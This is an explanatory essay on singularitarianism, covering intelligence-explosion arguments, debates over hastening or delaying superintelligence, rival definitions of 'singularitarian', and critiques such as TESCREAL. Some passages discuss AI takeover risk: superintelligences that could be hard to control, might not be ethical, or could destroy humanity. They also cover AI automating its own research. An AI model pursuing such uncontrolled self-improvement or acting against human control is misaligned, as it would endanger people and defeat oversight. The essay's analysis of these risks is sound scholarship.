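# Singularitarianism and the arguments for hastening or delaying a technological singularity

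## The singularity, the intelligence explosion and the question of timing

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history at which greater-than-human intelligence starts to change the world faster, or further, than people can foresee. Most writers on the subject think it would be caused by an intelligence explosion, in which machines repeatedly design better machines and capability climbs in a short time from about the human level to far above it. The expected result is superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task.

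Singularitarianism is the view that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and worth working for. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the word this meaning in his Singularitarian Principles of 2000. Other people who take the prospect just as seriously want superintelligence to come later, or never. Both camps tend to think that an intelligence explosion could happen and that it could end disease or end the human race. Much of their dispute is about timing, because they also tend to think that the date might affect which outcome occurs.

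### Three meanings of the word

In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technological progress so fast that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge used the term in its present sense in a 1983 opinion article and then in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He thought such intelligence might come from computers, large networks together with their users, very close links between person and machine, or biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, and he doubted that any law could stop it.

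By 2007 people were using the word "singularity" for at least three different claims. Yudkowsky sorted them into schools in a post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), the AI research organisation he founded. Each school has a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, is the best-known member of the accelerating-change school. Its core claim is that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. Its strong claim adds that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which forecasters can use to predict when a given technology will arrive. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the word "singularity" in roughly this sense in July 2026, when he said that "we are now in the singularity" and described it as one exponential curve without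 a decisive tipping point.

Vinge himself uses "singularity" to mean a limit to prediction, which Yudkowsky calls the event horizon. On this view, human brains have produced all progress so far, so technology that improves on those brains will make a future different in kind from anything before it. The strong version holds that nobody can know anything about that future, just as nobody can predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves without playing as well as it does. But a weak player who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will win. And if the world after superintelligence were completely unpredictable, hardly anyone could have a reason to want it sooner or later, since most such reasons rest on some guess about what it would bring. Vinge did not stick to the strong version himself, as he went on to discuss outcomes, including human extinction.

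The intelligence-explosion school holds that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version of this view, the loop resembles a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so that ability surges until it reaches physical limits.

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099 means predicting what superhuman minds will do, which is impossible under the strong event-horizon claim. It also means assuming that those minds will invent no faster than people do, which contradicts the intelligence explosion. Kurzweil's graphs, even if convincing, are therefore not a reason to believe in an intelligence explosion,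 which needs a separate argument.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version of it

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good made the short argument that nearly everyone since has used.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
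3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn, and the result is an intelligence explosion that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Many later quotations drop this condition. Vinge kept it but thought Good had not followed it up. He argued that such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Good thought the machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, and he opened his paper by saying that human survival depended on building it early.

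The fourth step is the weak one, because "better" does not specify how much better. Suppose the first machine improves on its maker by 10%, the second on the first by 5%, the third on the second by 2.5%, and so on. Every generation beats its predecessor, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the original maker. If each generation improves by 10% instead, fifty generations are enough for a hundredfold gain. Whether there is an explosion depends on which of these series is closer to the truth, and Good's four steps are compatible with both.

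The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument to make this assumption explicit. He distinguishes AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average human, from AI+, which is more intelligent than any human, and AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI before long, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades, which is cautious by the standards of this literature.

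Chalmers offers two arguments that AI will arrive. The first is that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people make the first AI. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to make it produce greater intelligence. The makers of a learning algorithm, however, can usually improve it or train it for longer. Chalmers calls such a method extendible, and he thinks that AI will either come from an extendible method or help people find one.

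The last step, from AI+ to AI++, uses Good's reasoning. Chalmers bases it on a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Given the thesis, a machine 10% better than its maker can build one at least 10% better than itself, and by mathematical induction the improvements continue until they reach AI++. The argument still works if the thesis holds only within one family of systems, for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. It also does not require a single quantity called intelligence. Programming ability would be enough, provided that it amplifies itself and that abilities people care about, such as doing science, increase along with it.

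Faster hardware could shorten this process. If machines that design hardware double their own speed after every two years of subjective work, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and an infinite series of doublings would take four years in total. Physics rules out infinitely many doublings, but a speed explosion is still a separate idea from an intelligence explosion, and either could happen without the other.

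Chalmers also qualifies each step of his argument with the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps a system from using a capacity it has, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to continue. He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people or machines choose to stop. His argument therefore allows for people to influence when a singularity happens.

### Whether the returns diminish

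In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, mainly attacks the growth assumption. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level, but he doubts that growth would stay fast across many orders of magnitude. He argues that such a strong claim needs correspondingly strong evidence. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold rise would take twenty years, which is slower than most accounts of an intelligence explosion.

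Thorstad's main evidence is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjustment for inflation. Chipmakers needed enormous increases in labour and capital to sustain Moore's law from 1971 to 2014, as the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad thinks that machine researchers would meet the same trouble, because the difficulty lies in the problems, whoever works on them. He also points to bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the last tenth not at all, the whole runs at most ten times faster. Chips are also approaching the size of atoms, and new plants cost billions of dollars. Finally, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear gains in performance across chess, Go, protein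 folding and weather prediction. Few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, though the number of transistors on the best chips grew by that factor, from 3,500 to 114 billion.

Chalmers's direct support for proportionality is thin. He points out that Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, and that it does not show what happens at the hundredth generation. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design such machines, so greater intelligence does not always bring greater design ability. Thorstad has the stronger argument here, and Chalmers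 had already called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his own.

Falling research productivity does not imply that an explosion is unlikely. It means that a fixed amount of research produces less progress, but in an intelligence explosion the amount of research grows, because better machines are better researchers, or more numerous ones. Suppose that each doubling of machine ability takes *c* times as much research as the doubling before it, and leaves the world with *d* times as much research capacity. Each doubling then takes *c*/*d* times as long as the last. Growth accelerates despite diminishing returns if *d* is larger than *c*, but slows if *c* is larger, and the explosion fizzles out. The eighteenfold fall in chip research productivity, spread over the twenty-one or so doublings of those 43 years, gives a *c* of only about 1.14, but nobody knows the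 value of *d*.

The bottleneck objection is harder to answer, since even an unlimited number of tireless researchers may have to wait for factories. How much that matters depends on which feedback loop is running. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes loops in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, because it needs only new training runs, and it will probably be automated first. If software gains are enough by themselves, an explosion could proceed for a while without new factories. If they are not, a slower explosion could still come from better chips.

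By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were doing a sizeable share of AI research under human direction. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claimed to have an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks of a few days, with people still setting the priorities. In an outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. Nobody has yet documented a self-sustaining loop, in which each generation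 of AI speeds up the next without people. Such a loop ought to increase the rate at which AI capabilities improve, which Epoch AI, an AI research institute, put at about 14 points a year since September 2024, based on the best score on its capabilities index (September 2026 data insight).

### Whether, when and how

Even a modest chance of an intelligence explosion raises practical questions that people often conflate: whether anyone should ever build superintelligence, when, and how. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban of unlimited duration. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes that they still seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay. A ban in this sense is a halt with no end date, whereas a pause is meant to end. Supporting either one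 leaves open whether superintelligence would be a good thing to have one day.

Chalmers expects minds that come from emulating or enhancing human brains to keep broadly human values, faults included, and he sees more risk in systems designed from scratch. Someone could therefore support superintelligence only if it comes from human brains. This position also partly settles the question of timing, because brain emulation has to wait for advances in neuroscience.

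A graph of *V*(*t*), the expected value of the whole future if superintelligence arrives at date *t*, helps to keep these questions apart. The default date, *t*₀, is when superintelligence would arrive if the agent in question did nothing to change it. Those who want to hasten its arrival think the curve is higher just before *t*₀ than at *t*₀, while those who want to delay it think the curve is higher just after. The value of a future without superintelligence is a horizontal line on the same graph, and those who say "never" believe that the curve stays below this line at every date. Different ways of building superintelligence have different curves.

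Whether to hasten or delay the singularity depends on the slope of the curve at the default date, *t*₀, but that slope does not determine where the peak is. If the default date is 2030, someone who thinks 2040 ideal and someone who thinks 2200 ideal will both favour a delay to 2040 but disagree about delaying further. The curve may also have more than one peak, so a two-year delay could make things worse even if a thirty-year delay would make them better.

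### What gives the curve its shape

Transition risk is the one-off chance that launching superintelligence ends in catastrophe. Bostrom compares it to heart surgery, in which the patient may die on the operating table but faces that danger only once. Background risk is the yearly chance of death or catastrophe from other causes, which adds up while the world waits. In the analogy, this is the risk from the diseased heart, which is unlikely to kill the patient on any given day but very likely to do so eventually if the operation is put off. Waiting for a more skilful surgeon makes the operation safer but gives the disease more time.

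*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts this trade into mathematics. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with human-level ability across the board; the model concerns superintelligent systems.) Let *b* be the yearly background risk of extinction and *r*(*t*) the transition risk of a launch at date *t*. Humanity has to survive until the launch and then survive the launch itself, so the chance that things go well is

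*V*(*t*) = e^(−*bt*) × (1 − *r*(*t*)).

Waiting pays as long as safety work raises the chance of a successful launch, in proportional terms, by more than *b* a year. If transition risk shrinks at a steady yearly rate *k*, the curve peaks when that risk has fallen to *b*/(*b* + *k*). With the post's sample figures, a background risk of 0.1% a year and safety progress of 10% a year, the peak comes at a transition risk of about 1%. Adding a starting risk of 10%, purely for illustration, gives these points on the curve:

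| Launch in year | Transition risk | Chance of surviving until then | *V*(*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 99.0% | 95.4% |
| 23 | 1.0% | 97.7% | 96.7% |
| 40 | 0.2% | 96.1% | 95.9% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

Anyone who accepts these numbers should want to delay the singularity if the default date is year 10 and hasten it if the default is year 40. The model is crude because it treats every good outcome as equally good, leaves out futures of great suffering, and uses a guess for the rate of safety progress.

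It also counts only whether humanity survives, which is a moral choice. On a person-affecting view, the only interests that count are those of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. A couple who decide against a second child therefore do that child no wrong, because the child never exists. On an impersonal view, the good of possible future people also counts, including whether they come to exist. If a village slowly empties because its young people are happy to stay childless, no resident is worse off, but on this view the good lives that nobody will live there are a loss.

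The choice between these views changes the background risk in the formula. On the impersonal view, the main danger in waiting is human extinction, which may be very unlikely in any one year. The person-affecting view counts the deaths of individuals, which occur at a much higher rate. Bostrom takes the average person alive today to have about 40 years left, which corresponds to a yearly risk of roughly 2.5%. If that figure replaces 0.1% and a successful launch would nearly abolish ordinary death, the acceptable transition risk rises from 1% to about 20%. With a starting risk of 10%, the person-affecting view recommends launching at once and the impersonal view recommends waiting 23 years, even though both assume the same facts about AI. At higher starting risks the person-affecting view would also recommend delay, so neither view always supports the same side.

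Giving the singularity a single date is a simplification, because building a superintelligent system and fully deploying it are different events. For many settings of his models, Bostrom favours hastening the first and then pausing briefly before the second, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

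## What makes someone a singularitarian

The word "singularitarian" has had at least four meanings since 1991. They differ in whether a singularitarian must only believe that a singularity can happen or must also approve of it and help bring it about. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2035 and campaigns to stop it is a singularitarian in some of these senses and close to the opposite in another.

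### Four definitions

Mark Plus, a writer in the Extropian movement, coined the word "singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believes the concept of a singularity, whether or not they approve of it or act on that belief. Extropians were technology enthusiasts, many of them libertarians, who hoped to overcome ageing and other human limits.

Yudkowsky (2000) gave the word its activist meaning in *The Singularitarian Principles*, which defines a singularitarian as someone who wants greater-than-human intelligence and "who works to that end". He wanted "-arian" to mean an active advocate, where earlier users had meant a believer, and "Singularity" to mean the event itself rather than just the idea of it. Belief alone does not make someone a singularitarian under this definition, though it still matters because few people work for something they think is impossible.

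In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil defined a singularitarian as someone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. Kurzweil looks forward to the singularity, but his definition does not require that. Someone who expects it to end the world, and decides to spend more time with her children as a result, would also qualify.

The futurist David Wood has "singularitarian" on his business card. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, he uses the word for a set of six views about AGI: it is possible, it could arrive within a few decades, it would change human existence fundamentally, people would find it very hard to control, some of the possible outcomes are terrible, and others are wonderful. Wood does not claim to know when AGI will arrive. He points out that the eminent physicist Lord Kelvin said in 1902 that no aeroplane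 would ever be a practical success, and that two pilots flew the Atlantic non-stop less than twenty years later. Kelvin's mistake is a good reason not to rule out early dates, though many other confidently predicted breakthroughs never came.

Much of Wood's case concerns control. Wood gives four reasons to doubt that a superintelligent machine would also be superethical, as some people expect, and would therefore refuse orders that would harm people. Clever people are not reliably good. A machine's idea of the best ethics might differ from ours, and it might think as little of destroying people as builders do of destroying an ant colony. Even if a perfect machine would protect people, the one that engineers build may have defects. And its makers might program it, on purpose or by mistake, not to act on its own ethical judgement.

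Someone could accept all six of Wood's views and still conclude that nobody should ever build AGI. Wood wants people to act before AGI exists, because he thinks that is the time to prevent harm, but steering a technology is different from working to create it.

| Definition | Belief | Approval | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus (1991) | The concept of a singularity is sound | Not required | Not required |
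| Yudkowsky (2000) | Greater-than-human intelligence is possible | Required | Required |
| Kurzweil (2005) | A singularity is coming, and the person understands it | Not required | Only reflection on one's own life |
| Wood | AGI is possible, perhaps soon, and hard to control | Not required | Not required, though Wood urges it |

People still use the word "singularitarian" loosely. According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, a wiki entry last updated in 2013, some apply it to anyone who predicts a singularity, and others to the merging of human minds with technology. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that those who kept to the activist meaning rename themselves "Elder Singularitarians". Michael Anissimov, who worked for Yudkowsky's institute, preferred a strict sense in which singularitarians advocate superintelligence and nothing else. This fits *Criticisms of the Singularity*,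 in which Anissimov and Mijic define the singularity as the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence.

Only Yudkowsky's definition combines belief, approval and action. The others describe an outlook well, but they apply the same name to people who want superintelligence and people who want to prevent it.

### Yudkowsky's nine principles

Yudkowsky listed four definitional principles, which a person must accept to count as a singularitarian, and five descriptive ones, which singularitarians tend to accept. In an early draft he tried to make every principle an absolute test that would apply even to a singularitarian AI, but he had to hedge most of them so heavily that they stopped being interesting. The descriptive principles rest on opinions about the universe that could turn out to be false without making the singularity less possible or desirable, so a person can reject one of them and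 still be a singularitarian.

Yudkowsky's first definitional principle, Singularity, concerns what a person expects to happen, and it allows many different answers. He claims that these differences should hardly affect what people do, so someone who expects only rapid economic growth and an end to hunger should work on about the same things as someone who expects the planet's whole mass to become tiny computers. This is doubtful, because rapid growth probably carries a much smaller transition risk than machines that take planets apart. People who expect such machines therefore have more reason to worry about when the transition happens and how the machines are designed.

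Activism is the requirement to act, and Yudkowsky treats it as a matter of degree. He gives 25% to someone who helps when an opportunity comes up, 50% to someone who looks for opportunities, and 80% to someone who plans and creates them. A singularitarian must have the will to act, though he admitted that in 2000 their activism might consist of waiting for something to do.

Under the principle of Ultratechnology, the singularity is a natural event that people cause by technical means. Yudkowsky contrasts pressing a button, which is technology, with chanting a spell, which is magic. Greater-than-human intelligence has to involve improved hardware, whether in a computer or a brain, so a brilliant new philosophy of life does not count. A singularity that is supposed to happen through destiny or moral necessity does not count either. Religious people can be singularitarians as long as their faith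 does not affect the engineering, but those whose real aim is to bring about Armageddon should call themselves Armageddonists.

Globalism requires a singularitarian to advocate a singularity for humanity as a whole and to be willing to share its fate. Yudkowsky compares this to libertarianism. A libertarian may want liberty for selfish reasons, or because an astrologer recommended it, but someone who wants liberty only for himself might as well support his own dictatorship.

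Another reason he built Ultratechnology and Globalism into the definition was his fear that other people would hijack the word. He expected publicity to attract mystics, and he thought singularitarians would be "correctly called Nazis" if they came to stand for a future that only some people would share. He therefore drew the line between the two groups of principles partly on logical grounds and partly to protect the movement's name.

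There are five descriptive principles. Apotheosis is the hope that every human being will be able to grow without limit, and the admission that this may be impossible. Solidarity is the idea that humanity faces the singularity together, and it includes Yudkowsky's case for reaching it quickly. Intelligence is respect for intelligence as the basis of all good decisions, including moral ones. Independence means that each singularitarian pursues the singularity as a personal goal and needs nobody's permission or leadership. Nonsuppression is a commitment not to use coercion against other people's technologies unless those people strike first.

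Nearly everything Yudkowsky said about speed is in his principles of Solidarity and Nonsuppression, so by Yudkowsky's own rules a person could disagree with him about hurrying the singularity and still be a singularitarian.

### Hard cases

Suppose a forecaster expects a singularity and dreads it. Plus would call her a singularitarian, and so would Kurzweil if she has thought about what it means for her own life. She also fits Wood's description if she accepts that things could go well. Yudkowsky would call her one only if she thinks every alternative is worse. He allows a singularitarian to regard the singularity as merely better than the other options and "not something to sing hosannas about", so someone who fears superintelligence but fears nuclear war more could qualify.

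Yudkowsky describes someone who wants a singularity only for herself. She believes the first person to upload (copy their mind into a computer) will take control and leave everyone else behind, and she intends to be that person. He calls her a posthumanist rather than a singularitarian. Selfishness alone doesn't disqualify her, since he accepts people who are "in it for the godhood" if they believe godhood is open to everyone. He would even accept someone who thinks the first group to build AI will control the universe, provided that person would let another singularitarian get there first.

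This last condition can exclude the head of an AI company who says that superintelligence will benefit everyone, but only if her company builds it. She does not meet it if she would count any rival's success as a failure. If she objects to her rivals because she thinks their systems are unsafe, it is less clear whether she meets the condition, since Yudkowsky also allows a singularitarian to support only a particular kind of singularity.

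Yudkowsky says people can take part in the singularity without being singularitarians. An engineer who builds AI for pay may do more to bring about superintelligence than any activist, even if he doesn't think the result desirable. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice gives Bob a million dollars to carry out a plan, and Bob hires Carol to write an AI. Carol is a singularitarian, so Yudkowsky sees her as using Bob to pursue her own goal. A colleague could write the same code without being a singularitarian, and might be just as willing to write tax software for the same salary. Being paid or hoping to get rich does not disqualify anyone, because the definition concerns what people advocate, not their motives.

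The hardest case is someone who wants superintelligence but only after a long delay. Yudkowsky's definition contains no date, so this person clearly meets the requirement of approval. Whether she also works "to that end" depends on the purpose of the delay. If she campaigns for a fifty-year pause so that safety research can catch up, she has a good claim to the name, just as someone who stops the builders of a cathedral until the ground is surveyed is still working for the cathedral. Her claim is weak if she says that superintelligence would be nice one day but only ever opposes it, does nothing to resolve her concerns and has no idea what would satisfy her, because her wish then has no effect on what she does.

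### From the fastest possible singularity to a global ban

In the Principles, dated 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's best chance of survival lay in "creating the Singularity as fast as possible", partly because he expected other technologies to cause a disaster first. To hasten the Singularity, he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence that same year. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

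Within eight months Yudkowsky had started to worry that high intelligence might not bring benevolence. In the revised text of April 2001, he recalled that he had once been sure a superintelligent being would be super-ethical. He still thought this was probably true, but he no longer knew whether such ethics would include anything people would recognise as kindness or love. He took seriously the possibility that superintelligences would have no reason to be fond of humans and would break them up for their atoms. He responded by working on "Friendly AI", meaning AI designed to be benevolent, but he kept the call for maximum speed in the text.

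In a 2008 autobiographical post, he wrote that someone as ignorant as his younger self should have refused to proceed until he knew that the ground was safe. This reversed the burden of proof he had set in 2000, when he wanted a reason to wait. The Principles ended up in a folder on his website named "obsolete".

In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large AI training runs. According to Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, his reason was that nobody, with the present understanding of AI, can program an artificial general intelligence that will not wipe out humanity. He also supported a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries that developed AI anyway, even if they had nuclear weapons. In 2025, he and Soares proposed a global ban.

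He no longer expected intelligence to produce goodness by itself, and he no longer thought that attempts to suppress a technology only make matters worse. His view of how valuable superintelligence would be if it went well seems to have changed much less.

Yudkowsky probably still meets the approval part of his own definition of a singularitarian, if Bostrom is right that he and Soares still want superintelligence eventually. It is harder to say whether he meets the part about action. In 2000 he defined a "Singularitarian" as "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity", and he counted a singularity that kills everyone as a singularity. A successful ban on building superintelligence would make that kind less likely for as long as it lasted. But he also said that someone who advocates only one kind of singularity can be a singularitarian. If that kind is one that people survive,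 a ban raises its chances on his present premises.

He can still call himself a singularitarian, but only by relying on one of the definition's qualifying clauses. Breaking Nonsuppression does not count against him, since that principle was only descriptive. He easily fits Wood's definition.

### Hubris and technocracy

Mike Treder's *Singing the Singularity* (2009) made the fullest early case against singularitarians from inside the futurist world. Treder was managing director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and called himself a transhumanist, someone who wants to use technology to overcome human limits. He still thought it reasonable to expect some discontinuity driven by intelligence, probably before the end of the century, and he wanted people to try to influence it for the better.

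He argued that people who treat an event as uncertain as the singularity as inevitable damage their own credibility, and that those who admit they cannot foresee its effects have no basis for calling it good. He thought it hopelessly arrogant to promise a "friendly" singularity when humans have used nearly every important technology, beginning with fire, to kill as well as to help. He also accused some singularitarians of claiming that only they could make the event safe. To him, this suggested a technocracy in which a few very clever people settle the big questions and treat democratic politics and regulation as obstacles.

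Supporters replied in the comments under the article, and one complained that Treder had taken his definition of singularitarianism, the belief that the singularity is "possible and desirable", from a declaration that Yudkowsky had written ten years earlier and no longer agreed with. The commenter also found the charges inconsistent, because Treder criticized the same people for assuming that the singularity must be good and for claiming that careful management could make it good. The commenter said that nobody who respected the Singularity Institute assumed the singularity must be good.

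Anissimov, who was on the institute's staff, wrote that most people seriously devoted to the idea held a more nuanced view than Kurzweil's. He denied that the institute's supporters were mostly against regulation, and cited a conference talk on arms control and intelligence explosions by Carl Shulman, one of its interns. He added that the fear that AI might improve itself beyond control rested on technical arguments, which critics should answer instead of looking for political motives behind them.

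The evidence supports the defenders on optimism. In a 2007 talk on the website of IEET, Treder's own institute, the sociologist James Hughes had already said that he agreed with most self-described singularitarians that AGI was possible and dangerous. But another commenter made the fair point in Treder's defence that far more people had met the singularity in Kurzweil's books than in the institute's online discussions, by a factor of about 10,000 on the commenter's guess, and that most of those readers simply wanted it to happen. Treder was wrong about the institute but may well have been right about the wider audience.

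The charge of technocracy is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky's principle of Globalism requires a singularitarian to be willing to share humanity's fate, but not to ask for its consent. Under his principle of Independence, a singularitarian needs nobody's permission. A small group could therefore follow all of Yudkowsky's principles and still impose an irreversible change on billions of people who had never heard of it.

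Several commenters connected this with the Singularity Summit of October 2009, where almost all the speakers were white men. Anissimov answered that few women worked in the relevant fields and that two of the institute's six employees were women. One critic replied that all seven of its directors were men. But even a balanced list of speakers would not have given the rest of the world a vote. A better answer is that governments can regulate AI, as Anissimov accepted, and that support for regulation has grown among people who share his concerns. Yudkowsky's proposed treaty would leave the decision to governments, though not necessarily democratic ones.

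### The comparison with religion

Treder also pointed to parallels with Christian millenarians, who expect a coming transformation of the world. He worried that people who expect superintelligence to fix poverty, war and climate change soon may see little reason to work on them now. Critics often call the singularity the "Rapture of the Nerds", after the belief that Jesus will carry the faithful off to heaven. In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan called it a religious vision and a pseudoscientific fantasy.

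Anissimov had addressed the "Rapture" phrase a few months before Treder's article, in a reply to the science fiction writer Charles Stross. Futurismic's *Zingback! Anissimov vs Stross* (2009) quotes Anissimov as saying that a singularity is very likely for any intelligent species that survives until it can enhance its own intelligence. He argued that people can engineer intelligence and that early forms of the necessary technologies already exist. This is at least the right kind of answer, since critics can test his reasons, but those two reasons alone don't show that a singularity is "very likely".

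In an exchange on the blog Amor Mundi (2007), a defender of singularitarianism accepted that some of its motives resemble religious ones, but argued that people also take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics for much the same reasons, and only the antibiotics cure infections. A belief's resemblance to religion therefore does not determine whether it is true. The resemblance can still be a reason for extra care, because people who badly want to escape death are likely to be lenient with arguments that they will.

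Some of the Principles read like a sermon. Yudkowsky wrote that he could look any abused child or cancer patient in the eye, because he was working to end all such suffering permanently. He also wrote that he could never promise this, and that most of his principles were open to challenge. He later gave up his central expectation when he found a flaw in the reasoning behind it, which people who hold a dogma don't usually do. But he also went from predicting salvation to predicting the end of the world, which will not reassure critics who suspect millenarianism.

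Treder's worry about complacency applies more strongly to Kurzweil's readers than to activists, because people who expect a good outcome to arrive on schedule can sit back, while activists think it depends on hard work and could easily fail. Even so, effort devoted to superintelligence can't also go to fighting malaria, and Treder's view that relieving present suffering is just as important does not depend on any comparison with religion.

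### Declining the label

Some people share much of the outlook but reject the name. In *4 Reasons I Don't Identify as a Singularitarian*, Lincoln Cannon (2016), a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, says that people associate the word with three attitudes he rejects. The first is the belief that the singularity is purely good, whereas he thinks it could bring wonder or horror. The second is fatalism, which he considers impractical because nobody knows that our choices make no difference, and people who believe they can help are more likely to try. The third is indifference to humanity's place in the future, which he calls immoral. His fourth reason is that the word is cumbersome.

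Yudkowsky's principles exclude fatalism, because Activism would be pointless if the outcome were fixed and Ultratechnology rules out destiny. They do not fully exclude indifference. In 2000 Yudkowsky thought that a singularity that killed everyone might still be a goal worth sharing. Globalism lets a singularitarian hold such a view, which Cannon would certainly reject, as long as he expects to die with everyone else.

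But Cannon then says he advocates transforming human beings into a compassionate and creative superintelligence. Under the Principles, greater-than-human intelligence counts whether it comes from a computer or an enhanced brain, and a singularitarian need not support both. If Cannon works for what he advocates, he is a singularitarian by the 2000 definition. He rejects the reputation the word had acquired by 2016, and he is entitled to, since a label that needs a page of explanation is not very useful.

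### The TESCREAL critique

In 2023, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres grouped singularitarianism with six other ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (the aim of spreading intelligence through space), rationalism (here meaning the community around Yudkowsky that tries to improve human reasoning), effective altruism (using evidence to find the best ways of doing good) and longtermism (giving great moral weight to the distant future).

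Their paper on the subject appeared in *First Monday* in 2024. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They say that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among people who want to build AGI. They also say that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders evade accountability. Their engineering argument is that nobody can properly test a system for safety if its purpose has no defined limits.

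Torres includes people who disagree sharply about the pace of AI. Effective accelerationists want it to advance as fast as possible, while many effective altruists fear it will cause human extinction, but Torres says the two camps have nearly the same vision of the future. Globaia notes in a simplified guide to the paper that not everyone associated with these ideologies accepts all of their views, and that the paper's claim is about the ideologies behind the race to AGI.

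Brennan thinks the concept is useful. A medieval peasant who heard American Republicans and Democrats argue would notice that both sides take elections and free speech for granted. Likewise, Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, who regards AI as the most beneficial invention in history, both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will help determine the future. An outsider who does not know these premises will struggle to follow their disagreement.

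Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. For example, effective altruists often worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan adds that Torres finds little evidence of people acting on the alarming thought experiments that longtermists discuss, and that much of the disagreement is about facts. A person who thinks AI could cause extinction within thirty years will worry more about AI than about climate change, whatever their philosophy.

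Hughes and Eli Sennesh have called TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that groups together incompatible ideas, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. But these ideas do overlap in some prominent cases. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both identify as transhumanists and have greatly influenced the debate about extinction from AI.

How well singularitarianism fits in the TESCREAL bundle depends on the definition. Brennan describes it as the belief that humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future, which is close to what Plus meant by the term in 1991. By that definition, accelerationists and supporters of a ban share an ideology, but only in the sense that both expect superhuman intelligence, since they disagree about how to respond to it. Under the activist definition from 2000, most accelerationists qualify, but supporters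 of a ban are doubtful cases at best.

A belief's eugenicist ancestry is a reason to ask who would benefit and who would decide, but it does not make the belief false or show what its present supporters want. Yudkowsky saw part of the danger in 2000, when he wrote the principle of Globalism, which excludes anyone who wants a singularity for a chosen few. However, a definition cannot stop people with other aims from building AI, and the principle does not answer claims that companies' existing AI products harm marginalised groups.

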